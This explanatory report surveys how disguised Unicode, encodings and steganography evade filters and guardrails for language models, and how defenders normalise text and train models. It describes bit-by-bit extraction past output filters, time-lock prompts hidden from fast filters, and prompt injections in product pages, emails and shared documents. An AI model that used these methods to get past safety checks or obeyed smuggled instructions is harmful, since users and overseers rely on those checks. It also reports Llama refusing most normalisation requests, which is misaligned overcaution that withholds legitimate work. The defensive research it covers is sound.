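The Unicode Consortium recommends strict rules for the part of an email address before the @ sign and more lenient ones for the display name. In "Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>, "joe31834" is subject to the strict rules, which include a ban on mixed number systems and all invisible formatting characters. The display name, "Joey", may contain mixed scripts, emoji, the left-to-right mark and two similar marks, but not the controls that could rearrange the address next to it.

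Filters need to treat a person's legal name leniently, even though a form may store it in a short field like a username. Ms Tsuji can't choose another surname to suit a filter, as she could with a username.

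## Why disguises cannot all be listed

A filter that looks for disguised words in a list has to contend with the number of ways to write each word. Take "strawberry", which has ten letters. Suppose each letter has five spellings, the plain one and four lookalikes, and each of the nine gaps between letters can hold one of three invisible characters or nothing. The number of forms is:

5¹⁰ × 4⁹ = 9,765,625 × 262,144 = 2,560,000,000,000

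A program that went through a million forms a second would need about a month.

A defender can still filter out these forms without storing them, by using a table that replaces each lookalike with its plain letter and deletes the invisible characters. "Strawberry" contains eight different letters, so the table needs 32 replacements and three deletions. Those 35 rules restore the plain word from all 2.56 trillion forms in one pass. Each additional letter multiplies the number of forms but adds at most four rules.

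### Gaps in the table

The argument fails if the table is incomplete. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the blogger paultendo, puts the Unicode Consortium's list of lookalikes at 6,565 characters and names coverage as the list's main problem. The blogger's search for missing lookalikes of Latin letters, described earlier, found 793 candidates.

One missing rule does a lot of damage. Suppose the table lacks one of the four lookalikes of r, which occurs three times in "strawberry". The share of forms that it still restores completely is:

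(4/5)³ = 51.2%

The other 1.25 trillion forms get past an exact match, and an attacker needs only one of them. The filter could also catch near matches with one letter wrong. But the attacker could then replace all three r's with the missing lookalike, and the filter would confuse short words such as "tea" and "ten".

Nobody can permanently complete a table of lookalike characters, because resemblance depends partly on the font and Unicode keeps growing. The Unicode Consortium (2025) added 4,803 characters in version 17.0, bringing the total to 159,801. A year later, version 18.0 increased that total by 8.1%. Most of the additions in both versions were ideographs, few of which look like Latin letters, so the number of lookalikes for English probably grows much more slowly than Unicode itself.

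Software also takes time to support each new version of Unicode. ICU, a widely used library for handling Unicode text, added support for version 18.0 on 27 October 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026). That was 41 days after the standard came out, and each service then had to install the update.

Still, lookalike characters, unlike codes, are limited in number. With enough work, people could compare every assigned character in every common font.

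### How any choice can carry a message

Suppose two people agree that a message starting with "Hi" means 0 and one starting with "Hello" means 1. Each greeting then carries one bit, and eight greetings can encode one ASCII letter. In general, a choice among k options carries log₂ k bits. Choosing one of the 2.56 trillion forms of "strawberry" can therefore carry about 41 bits, which is enough to encode a different word of up to five letters.

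A complete table of lookalikes would close this channel by reducing all the forms of a character to one. A sender could still hide information in other choices, such as whether to write "Hi" or "Hello", or how to order a shopping list. The order of ten different items can carry almost 22 bits. A filter would have to allow only one message to remove every such choice.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to a model's answers. Suppose a filter allows a model to say only "yes" or "no". A user can ask the model to write out a forbidden answer privately as bits, then report the first bit as "yes" for 1 or "no" for 0. The user then asks for each remaining bit in a new conversation. At eight bits per character, the word "tea" would take 24 conversations, and an answer of 500 characters would take 4,000.

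The attack also requires the model to produce exactly the same answer each time and convert it to bits without mistakes. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues thought that GPT-4 would struggle with this but that later models might manage it. Even then, a service could notice a user who opened thousands of nearly identical conversations, and a filter that can't close a channel may still make it too slow to be useful.

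### Codes within codes

Anyone can encode text more than once, with the same code or different ones. Base64 turns "tea" into "dGVh", and a second round turns that into "ZEdWaA==". With five codes and up to four layers, there are 780 possible sequences. A defender doesn't need to list them, because five decoders can remove the layers one at a time.

Decoding text before filtering it works only for codes the defender has a decoder for, and people can invent new ones. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute the letters of the English alphabet for one another. A defender could break many of these codes by counting how often each letter occurs, but that works poorly on short messages.

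A user can also explain a new code to the model. In an example from Glukhov and colleagues, the user sends the string "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo" and tells the model to move each letter back three places, which gives "all animals are equal" without the spaces. The user also asks for the answer in code, so neither the input nor the output contains the plain sentence.

The user's explanation of the code is visible to a guardrail that reads the whole conversation. But a guardrail that checks one message at a time may miss it if the user explains the code in one message and uses it in the next. Blocking every such explanation would also affect people who are solving puzzles or learning to program.

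### What one scanner detected

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes what each layer of a filter misses. The study covers AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay for people. A dishonest merchant can put instructions to the agent in a product description, so the researchers built a scanner for merchants' text. It looks for suspicious phrases, compares the text with harmless examples, and checks for signs such as the name of a payment function.

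The table shows which disguises the scanner detected without any decoding step.

| Disguise | Detected? | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | Yes | |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | |
| Full-width letters | Yes | |
| HTML entities (web codes for characters) | Yes | |
| Text in six languages other than English | Yes | |
| Text marked as program code | Yes | |
| Text in web-page comments | Yes | |
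| A name split across several fields | Partly | Join the pieces |
| Base64 | No | Decode first |
| URL encoding | No | Decode first |

URL encoding, which web addresses use for special characters, writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so "tea" becomes "%74%65%61". The paper doesn't give the number of tests behind each row, so a "yes" may be based on only a few examples. Still, the general pattern is plausible. The scanner detected all three character-level disguises but missed two codes made entirely of ordinary ASCII characters.

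### Decoding until nothing changes

Louck and colleagues did not test nested codes, such as compressed text inside Base64. They propose running all the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the result after each round. They regard this as an engineering extension of their scanner.

Scanning a single chain of codes takes a reasonable amount of time. The scanner took an average of 15.6 milliseconds per merchant response on a laptop, so four extra levels would add about 62 milliseconds. The total grows quickly if the next code is unknown. Trying three decoders in every order up to four levels produces 120 versions of the text, which would take almost two seconds to scan. Many versions would be gibberish that the program could discard before scanning.

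With some codes, repeated decoding never stops changing the text. A second thirteen-place shift, for example, turns "grn" back into "tea". The program has to remember the versions it has already produced or stop after a set number of rounds. It also needs a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand enormously. An attacker who knows the limit on rounds can add one more layer, but legitimate messages rarely have many layers, so a service can reject any text that reaches the limit.

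Text that could be either plain or encoded is harder to deal with. The English word "ends" is also valid Base64 for "zwl", which could be a product code. Shifting each letter thirteen places turns "envy" into "rail", and nothing in the text shows which word the writer meant. A programmer may ask why a web address contains "%25", and decoding this to "%" would remove the code the question is about. A filter should therefore decode only a copy and leave the text the model receives unchanged.

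Even then, every decoded copy adds another chance of a false alarm. The AP2 scanner wrongly blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it blocked six of 50 difficult samples, including returns policies in Hebrew and program code that mentioned payments. The scanner uses the most severe verdict from any of its checks, so adding a check can never turn a "block" into a "pass", as Louck and colleagues prove. They present this as an advantage because a new check can't cause new misses. However, a new check also can't remove existing false alarms, and it can add more.

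Decoding also doesn't help when an attacker rewords an instruction in plain text, because there is nothing to decode. Louck and colleagues had two language models reword malicious instructions this way, using the scanner's verdict to try again after each failure. At least one of the models got 58% of the instructions past the scanner. The team therefore treats the scanner as a secondary defence and relies mainly on checks of the transaction, such as whether the price in the cart matches the displayed price.

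In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that invisible characters can affect a model without spelling a message, so searching for decodable messages is not enough. Deleting the characters avoids this problem because it removes them whether or not they spell a message.

### The limits of judging text by its meaning

Glukhov and colleagues give two mathematical arguments that no filter, however clever, could recognise every forbidden message whatever code it is written in. Both concern "semantic censorship", which means allowing or blocking text by its meaning rather than by a fixed pattern of characters.

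The first argument is that a prompt can contain a program, and no method can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever print "tea". This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P silently and then prints "tea". The second program prints "tea" only if P finishes. A perfect filter for "tea" could therefore be used to tell whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

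Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory and running time. But virus detection shows that judging what a program will do is difficult in practice too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that rejects every program it cannot verify, which could be safe but would reject many harmless programs.

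The second argument does apply to texts of limited length, but only to a model's outputs. Suppose a quiz assistant must not reveal that the answer is Paris, and a filter allows the sentence "Nice weather today". A user could have told the model to write that sentence in place of "The answer is Paris". If the filter must block forbidden content in any code the user might know, it must also block "Nice weather today". The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

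This result holds only for a model that can apply any code the user describes, alone or with tools. It also depends on a very strict definition, which forbids any sentence that some code could turn into a forbidden message, even if nobody has agreed on that code. Few services need a guarantee that strong. A filter that reads the prompt as well as the output may find the instruction to use the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say their result does not rule out input filtering.

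### Hiding a message from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) address input filtering in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof relies on the filter having less computing time than the model. This is realistic, since a filter as expensive to run as the model would roughly double the cost of each request.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In the original design, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n at each step. The result is:

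r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 6, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Each step needs the previous answer, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation.

The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut because they know that 55 = 5 × 11. They divide 2⁶ by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which leaves a remainder of 24, and then compute 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. The exponent in the shortcut stays below 40 even if t is a billion. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody else can find them from n. The final remainder provides the key to the encrypted message.

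The attacker then hides the puzzle and the message in harmless text. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. When "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely, the attacker can choose "tea" if the next hidden bit is 0 and "coffee" if it is 1. The hidden bits look random, so the prompt looks like harmless text from the same language model. The receiving model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the receiving model has no time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

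The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings while it is in use. From these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that there are language models that no fast filter can protect. They don't prove this for any model now in use. The model in the proof recovers hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them because the researchers designed it to.

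Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 attack on software-run contracts on the Ethereum network, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is broader than what they prove, because a developer has to protect one particular model, not every possible model. They would reply that developers don't understand how their models work internally well enough to be sure what those models will do with an unusual prompt. That is a good reason not to rely on an input filter alone, but it doesn't show that a filter is useless against Base64 or Cyrillic lookalikes.

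Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it, as input sanitisation does. They show that these filters can also fail if someone can hide a watermark (a concealed pattern) in text so that it survives the edits. For example, a message hidden in word choices, such as "tea" instead of "coffee", would survive a filter that only cleans up characters. Rewording the whole prompt might remove the message, but might also change what the user asked.

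### Only codes the model can decode

These arguments all assume that the model can recover the message. If a model can't decode a text, alone or with its tools, the text can't give it instructions, though it may still disturb the model's behaviour. So a defender can ignore most of the codes people could invent and concentrate on those that work on the model being defended.

A service can use a harmless instruction to test which encoded instructions its model follows. It could encode "Reply with the word tea" in each common code, first in one layer and then in several. The test should include versions with and without an explanation of the code, because a user who writes the whole prompt can supply one.

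The test also has to include the model's tools, because most of the models Graves tested decoded far more when they could run Python. A model without such tools may manage only a few familiar codes and lose track after several layers of encoding, but a model with them may be able to decode anything the user can describe in a few lines of code, in which case no list of codes would be complete. The results apply only to the model and tools tested, so a service has to repeat the test whenever it changes either.

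## Teaching filters and models to read disguised text

When a lookalike character isn't listed in any table, a person can usually work out the word from the surrounding letters, and a language model often can too. Developers can use a language model to clean text before it reaches a filter, or they can train the filter or the protected model to handle disguised text directly.

### Restoring text with a language model

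Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested two ways of restoring disguised tweets. In the indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, so "fundіng" with a Cyrillic і becomes "fund_ng", and a language model fills in the blanks. In the direct method, the model receives the disguised text and replaces the non-Latin characters itself, so it can also use what it learned about them in training.

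The team needed disguised tweets with a known plain version. They took 1,000 real offensive tweets that contained homoglyphs and wrote out the plain form of each disguised word by hand, which gave 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. They inserted these spellings into a different collection of tweets to make 29,846 altered tweets. They used 1,100 of these to write and tune the prompts and the rest for the main test. They also tested on 700 real disguised tweets that people had restored by hand.

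The scores below are cosine similarities, which compare the restored text with the plain version, with each text represented as a list of numbers. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

| Method | Altered tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
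| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Every method did worse on the real tweets than on the altered ones. On the real tweets, Llama also did worse than Unidecode, an ordinary program that replaces foreign letters using a fixed table. The real tweets were more heavily disguised, needing an average of 10.69 single-character edits to restore, compared with 6.20 for the altered tweets. After GPT-4o-mini's direct method, the real tweets still needed an average of 3.44 edits and the altered ones 1.03.

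The older tools in this comparison were weak baselines. Unidecode replaces characters by sound, and Cyrillic р sounds like an r, so "soap" with a Cyrillic р becomes "soar". The team did not test a table based on appearance, such as the Unicode Consortium's, which turns р into p. Most homoglyphs in the tweets were Cyrillic, so such a table would probably have restored many of them. A language model should do better on characters missing from such a table. New homoglyphs appeared in the real tweets every year from 2009 to 2022, but the team did not score these separately.

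The indirect method fails when a word consists entirely of lookalikes, because only underscores remain. The real tweets contained 172 such disguised spellings. In a sample of 200 tweets, GPT-4o-mini also left at least one underscore in 15 tweets and Llama in 20, mostly in hashtags, where people often use underscores as spaces.

Other failures came from the models' safety training, and they make a normaliser least reliable on the messages that a filter most needs to check. Both models sometimes censored a swear word with asterisks instead of restoring it. Llama also refused some requests, depending on the examples in the prompt. With the worst set, it refused 95.1% of the tweets. High refusal rates usually occurred when an example contained offensive language.

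### What the cleaning did for hate-speech classifiers

Cooper and colleagues then ran four hate-speech classifiers on the 700 real tweets. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The first two columns below show the lowest and highest F1 scores among the four classifiers before the team trained them. For the last two columns, the team trained the classifiers on part of the 700 tweets, cleaned in the same way, and tested them on the rest.

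| Cleaning | Lowest, as found | Highest, as found | Lowest, after training | Highest, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama, direct | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| By hand | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o-mini's cleaning was almost as good as a person's for classifiers not trained on these tweets. After training, cyrtranslit, a simple program that converts Cyrillic to Latin, came within a few points of it. Its fixed table makes the same mistake every time, so a classifier can probably learn that "soar" sometimes means "soap". Llama's mistakes varied more, and all four classifiers scored lower when trained on its output than when trained on the uncleaned tweets. A service with enough labelled examples of disguised text may therefore not need a language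 model for cleaning, and a weak one could make its classifier worse.

### Properly multilingual text

Both methods assume that non-Latin characters should be replaced. This suits English tweets, but not a question about a foreign word. If someone asks what чай means, the indirect method turns the question into "What does ___ mean?" and the model has to invent a word. The direct method could also replace чай with Latin letters, since its prompt tells the model to replace all non-Latin characters. The experiment does not show how often either error would happen, because its tweets were disguised Latin text.

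A program could leave alone any word written entirely in one script. That would protect чай, but also words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as the 172 spellings that defeated the indirect method. A language model could use the rest of the sentence to tell the two apart, but it would need instructions to restore disguised words and leave foreign ones unchanged, which is a different task from the one the team tested.

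Uzbek is a harder case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes a model that repairs lookalike errors in scanned Uzbek. If the model's version of a line differs from the original by more than three single-character edits, the system keeps the original. This lets the model repair one or two homoglyphs but prevents it from rewriting the line.

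The limit suits scanned books better than security filters. An attacker who disguised four letters in a line would exceed it, and the filter would then receive the disguised original. A filter could instead check both the original and edited versions and treat a large number of edits as suspicious. It might then flag genuine Russian or Uzbek text, but at least the system wouldn't have rewritten it.

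### Instructions aimed at the normaliser

A normalising model has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions to that model. A message could tell it to return a harmless sentence, which the filter would then check instead of the original. Language models that judge safety have a similar weakness. However, the training in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) cut the success rate of one such attack from 75.0% to about 1%, even on variants left out of the training.

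An ordinary program can limit the damage by comparing the normaliser's output with its input. Restoring "fundіng" should change only the Cyrillic і. If plain English letters have changed, or whole words are missing, the program can reject the output. This check can't confirm that a word made entirely of lookalikes was restored correctly, because the word has no plain letters to compare.

The developer can also use a small model trained only to restore words, which has probably had little training in following instructions. Moffett and Dhingra (2025) tested this in *Close or Cloze?* with ByT5, a Google model that reads text as bytes. They disguised 7,911 English words in nine ways, grouped into three classes: sound-alike spellings, typing errors, and visual lookalikes. They then asked models and people to recover each word without any surrounding text.

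People recovered 63.2% of the visually disguised words, though this understates how many they recognised because they sometimes mistyped a word they had read correctly. A ByT5 model with 580 million parameters recovered about 79% after training on visual disguises, and GPT-4 recovered about 75% with 50 examples in its prompt.

When the researchers trained ByT5 only on the other two classes, its score on visual disguises fell to about 22%. GPT-4 still recovered about 73% when its examples came from the other classes. A small normaliser can therefore beat a much larger model on the disguises it was trained for, but it may perform poorly on a new kind.

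### Cleaning text around a trained classifier

Developers can also combine a fixed cleaning program with a trained classifier. They then have to decide whether to clean the training text, the text the classifier checks in use, or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all the combinations for a classifier that detects AI-written text.

Their program uses a table to replace lookalike characters, simplifies quotation marks, removes accents and format characters (Unicode category Cf), and tidies spaces. Much of the training text came from RAID, a public collection that includes the same articles under twelve kinds of attack. Three of the attacks change only characters or spaces, so cleaning turned each attacked article back into an exact copy of the original. The team's software then deleted the duplicates, which cut a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.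 The classifier therefore trained on no examples of those three attacks.

The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each version detected when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Checking text as received | Checking cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Almost all the differences came from two attacks, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. The version trained on cleaned text detected 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces when it checked them as received. Training on the text as collected raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%. Also cleaning the text before checking it raised both to 96.98%, the same as for texts without an attack. The paper's summary compares the first pair of figures with the last, so the difference reflects both the change in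 training and the cleaning.

The main practical risk is using the cleaning program in training but not on the live server. The evidence for leaving the training text uncleaned when the server cleans its input is weaker, because the difference is only about two points (94.52% against 96.57%). Mady and colleagues trained each version only once. In a separate check, three runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by 10.68 points. The versions in the table shared a starting point, which makes them easier to compare, but the team still treats small differences as only indicative. Training on cleaned text also meant training on fewer texts, which may explain part of the gap.

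Cleaning the checked text did not measurably worsen results on two other English collections, which contained no Unicode attacks. Developers can add this cleaning step to an existing classifier without retraining. However, the program would also turn "año" into "ano" and delete Persian non-joiners, and the English tests could not reveal that damage. The team leaves open whether the method would work for other scripts.

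The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) has a similar cleaning step. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, closes gaps between letters, shortens repeated letters, and reverses leetspeak (digits used as letters, as in "t3a"), but leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. The team tested the classifier on 520 harmful Polish prompts disguised in six ways. They measured macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for five categories, such as hate and crime) and the share of the classifier's category decisions that the disguise changed.

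| Disguise | Macro F1 without cleaning | With cleaning | Decisions changed without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces between letters | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
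| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The undisguised prompts scored an F1 of 0.496. On average, the disguises lowered the score by about 0.09, and cleaning recovered 0.069 of that. Homoglyphs did relatively little harm, so most of the recovery came from disguises that can be made with plain ASCII letters. The program does not restore missing accents, because it can't determine where they belong.

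Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop". They wrote both the disguises and the program that reverses them, and three of the disguises had also been used to train the classifier. The results therefore do not show how well the program would work against an attacker who studied it and chose a different disguise. The test also can't show whether cleaning causes false alarms, because all 520 prompts are harmful. False alarms are a concern because, in other tests without disguises, the classifier wrongly flagged between 10.9% and 85.5% of the texts labelled acceptable.

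### Training on disguised examples

A developer can train the classifier on disguised text with the correct labels instead of cleaning each message. This is a form of adversarial training, and it teaches the classifier to give "tea" the same label whether the "a" is Latin or Cyrillic. When in use, the classifier needs no table of lookalike characters, and the user's text stays unchanged.

Training helps with disguises close to those in the examples, but small differences can matter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on several disguises of Russian text. One disguise imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout, which turns чай into "xfq" because those letters share keys. In the training data, it turned five less common letters into punctuation marks, but in the test data it left them in Cyrillic. The guardrail missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised this way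 in the test.

The developers then made the two versions match, adjusted the mix of disguised examples and retrained the guardrail. The rate of missed requests fell to 12.5% without a larger model. This is a big improvement, but the test no longer measures how the guardrail handles an unfamiliar disguise.

The same guardrail wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless disguised requests, compared with 1.6% of harmless requests in normal spelling. In successive rounds of training, reducing missed attacks on disguised text repeatedly increased false alarms, and vice versa. These false alarms would affect, among others, people who forget to switch keyboards or type digits in place of letters.

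More training examples do not necessarily solve this. Mady and colleagues trained their classifier on about six times as many attacked texts, and its score rose only 0.55 points on the test collection that contains these attacks and fell 3.42 points on another that does not.

### Models that read bytes or characters

The tokeniser causes part of the problem, because one altered letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares five tokenisers and reports that altering a given share of characters changed the token sequence six to ten times as much as altering the same share of words. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenisers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors than those with smaller pieces.

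A byte-level model such as ByT5 avoids the sudden change. It reads "tea" as the bytes 74 65 61 and the version with a Cyrillic а as 74 65 D0 B0, so the first two bytes stay the same. But it still has to learn that D0 B0 can stand for the same letter as 61, because the byte values don't indicate this. ByT5 scored poorly on visual disguises after training on other kinds, which shows that a model that reads bytes still needs relevant examples.

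Byte-level models also have to process longer sequences. English uses one byte per letter, Russian two and Hindi three, so a Russian or Hindi message can take more computation than an English one with the same number of characters, and leave less room for the answer. Firestone and colleagues point out that these differences create severe disparities between languages. Models that write bytes can also produce sequences that are not valid UTF-8, which other software may reject or misread.

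Training with noise can make an ordinary model less sensitive to altered text without replacing its tokeniser. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports that training on text with altered characters lowered a model's sensitivity to such changes from 0.30 to 0.17 on the paper's measure. Training on text with altered words lowered it by the same amount, so the benefit may not require training on the exact disguise. The changes were random, however, and an attacker can choose the ones that work best.

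### Training a model to keep refusing

The protected model usually has its own safety training, which may stop a request that gets past the guardrail. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that this training often depends too much on a single internal signal. They compare this to a system that fails open, like a lock that releases when it loses power, rather than one that fails closed and stays locked.

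The signal is a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model calculates as it processes text. In the simplest method for finding it, researchers subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. They can then remove the direction r from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h·r ÷ r·r) r

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component along r and is otherwise unchanged. Removing one such direction made four models answer many harmful prompts they had previously refused. Jailbreaks had a similar effect, weakening the signal by up to 83%.

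Coalson and Hong's training method builds several signals that can each cause a refusal:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse these prompts anyway, and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in the main experiments.

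After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When the researchers instead removed only the latest direction in each round of training, the rate later rose to 97%.

After training with Coalson and Hong's method, the average attack success rate across five models and six jailbreaks was 1.6%. Before training, it had ranged from 10.9% to 47.5% depending on the model. The best of the other training methods reached 2.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coalson and Hong's method usually preserved more helpful answers, but it still caused some unnecessary refusals. Before training, Gemma 2 9B answered all 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and afterwards it answered 76% of them.

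The results for disguised text are harder to interpret because the attacks rarely worked even before training. The researchers encoded harmful requests in Base64, shifted each letter thirteen places, or removed the vowels. The average success rate across the three methods fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. A test with random changes to spelling and capitalization is more informative. An attacker who could try up to 7,200 variants of each request succeeded against Llama 2 7B for 98% of requests before training and 14% afterwards. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 82% to 12%. Neither test included homoglyphs or invisible characters, and all the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

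### Whether better reading helps attackers

A model that reads disguised text poorly can look as if it has had good safety training. In Coalson and Hong's tests, the original models gave almost no harmful answers to requests in Base64 and none to requests in ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places, but they gave harmful answers to 3.5% of requests with only the vowels removed. Small models can probably guess words without vowels more easily than they can decode whole sentences. If so, a later version that could decode Base64 might answer more of those requests unless it had also learned to refuse them.

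The larger models that Moffett and Dhingra tested were generally better at recovering words. On visual disguises, given no examples, Llama 2 7B scored 30.9 percentage points below people, GPT-3.5 up to 3.7 points below, and GPT-4 11.3 points above. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokeniser, so the difference between their scores must have another cause. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that newer popular models restore many homoglyphs unaided but still fail on some that people read easily, including one lookalike of the digit 7.

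If only the protected model gets better at reading disguised text, attackers have more ways to write requests that it understands and the guardrail misses. Improving the guardrail's reading narrows this gap, although it may add false alarms. Developers can't keep a general assistant bad at reading misspelled words, because ordinary users make typing errors and expect it to understand them. But they can train it on disguised requests, teaching it to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest normally.

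Training helps more with some disguises than others. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova recommend cleaning text as a supplement to retraining, though they consider retraining better suited to changes in meaning. There is little reason to teach a model to read sentences hidden in tag characters, since a service can delete those characters everywhere except in flag emoji.

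## Where an application has to check its input

Suppose someone asks an assistant to read an email about a tea tasting, check the venue's website and add the date to her calendar. She writes only one sentence of the text the model receives. An attacker who can't change her request may still be able to change the email or the website.

| Entry or exit point | Who controls the text | What a check there can see |
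|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user, who may have pasted someone else's text | Every code point, but not the source of pasted text |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever wrote the tool | The whole description, before any task starts |
| Email | The sender | Characters, formatting, links and the sender's address |
| File | Its author | Fonts and colours too, until software extracts the text |
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | The page's code, and its appearance if software draws it |
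| Memory | The model, which may have saved a stranger's text | A short note, often without its source |
| Tool output | The tool and whoever supplied its data | Text after the tool has decoded or joined it |
| Model's answer | The model, influenced by everything above | Proposed actions and links, before they take effect |
| Log | The application | Whatever the application stored |

Applications usually join these pieces into one prompt, and they need to check the input both before and after joining it. The first check can use the source of each piece to treat a stranger's email more strictly than the user's request. The second can find a word that an attacker has split between pieces.

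### What checks at each point can miss

Converting a document can destroy the evidence that a check needs. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes emails that hide instructions to Google's assistant Gemini in tiny or white type. Gemini's summary of such an email may contain a false warning that tricks the user into giving away a password. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* reports a similar attack on ChatGPT through a shared document that looked like a company's policy on meetings but contained a 300-word prompt in white, size-one type.

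A character filter does not flag text hidden by its colour or size. Software that converts an email or document to plain text discards this formatting, so a check for formatting that hides text has to run before the conversion. A check for unusual characters has to run after it, because the conversion can turn HTML character codes into the characters they stand for.

Web pages are harder to check for instructions because many legitimate pages, such as recipes and manuals, contain them. When Louck and colleagues tested their payment scanner on difficult samples, two of the six false alarms came from tutorials with numbered steps.

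Tool descriptions are easier to check because they seldom change. A developer can review a description once, store the approved version and block any later version that differs by even one code point. Memory needs a new check each time the application reads from it. *Unvalidated Trust* warns that stored text can return to a model without anyone evaluating it again. The filter may also have improved since the application saved the text.

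Text can also change after it has passed a filter. *Unvalidated Trust*, a paper by the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz, describes a Base64 string that decodes to a German sentence meaning "Tell the user the risks of wheat beer." In a benchmark of such strings, Schwarz presented the code as a riddle and asked three models only to decode it, 100 times each. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp went beyond decoding in 35 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8. When Schwarz presented the same code as a program to analyse, none of the models did so in 300 trials.

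The results show that a model may treat decoded text as a request. These models had no tools, so the results don't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action. Schwarz recommends putting decoded text through the same checks as new input. An application can do this when a tool decodes the text, because the tool returns its output to the application. When the model decodes the text itself, the application may not see the decoded text until it appears in the answer.

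Checking the answer can therefore catch what an input filter misses. In another test, Schwarz gave the three models a database command with zero-width characters between its words and examined the structured data they returned. GPT-4o returned the command without the invisible characters in all 100 trials, DeepSeek in 92 and Gemini in 40. A simple word match would have missed the command in the input but found it in most of the answers. But a model with tools may already have acted by the time its answer is checked.

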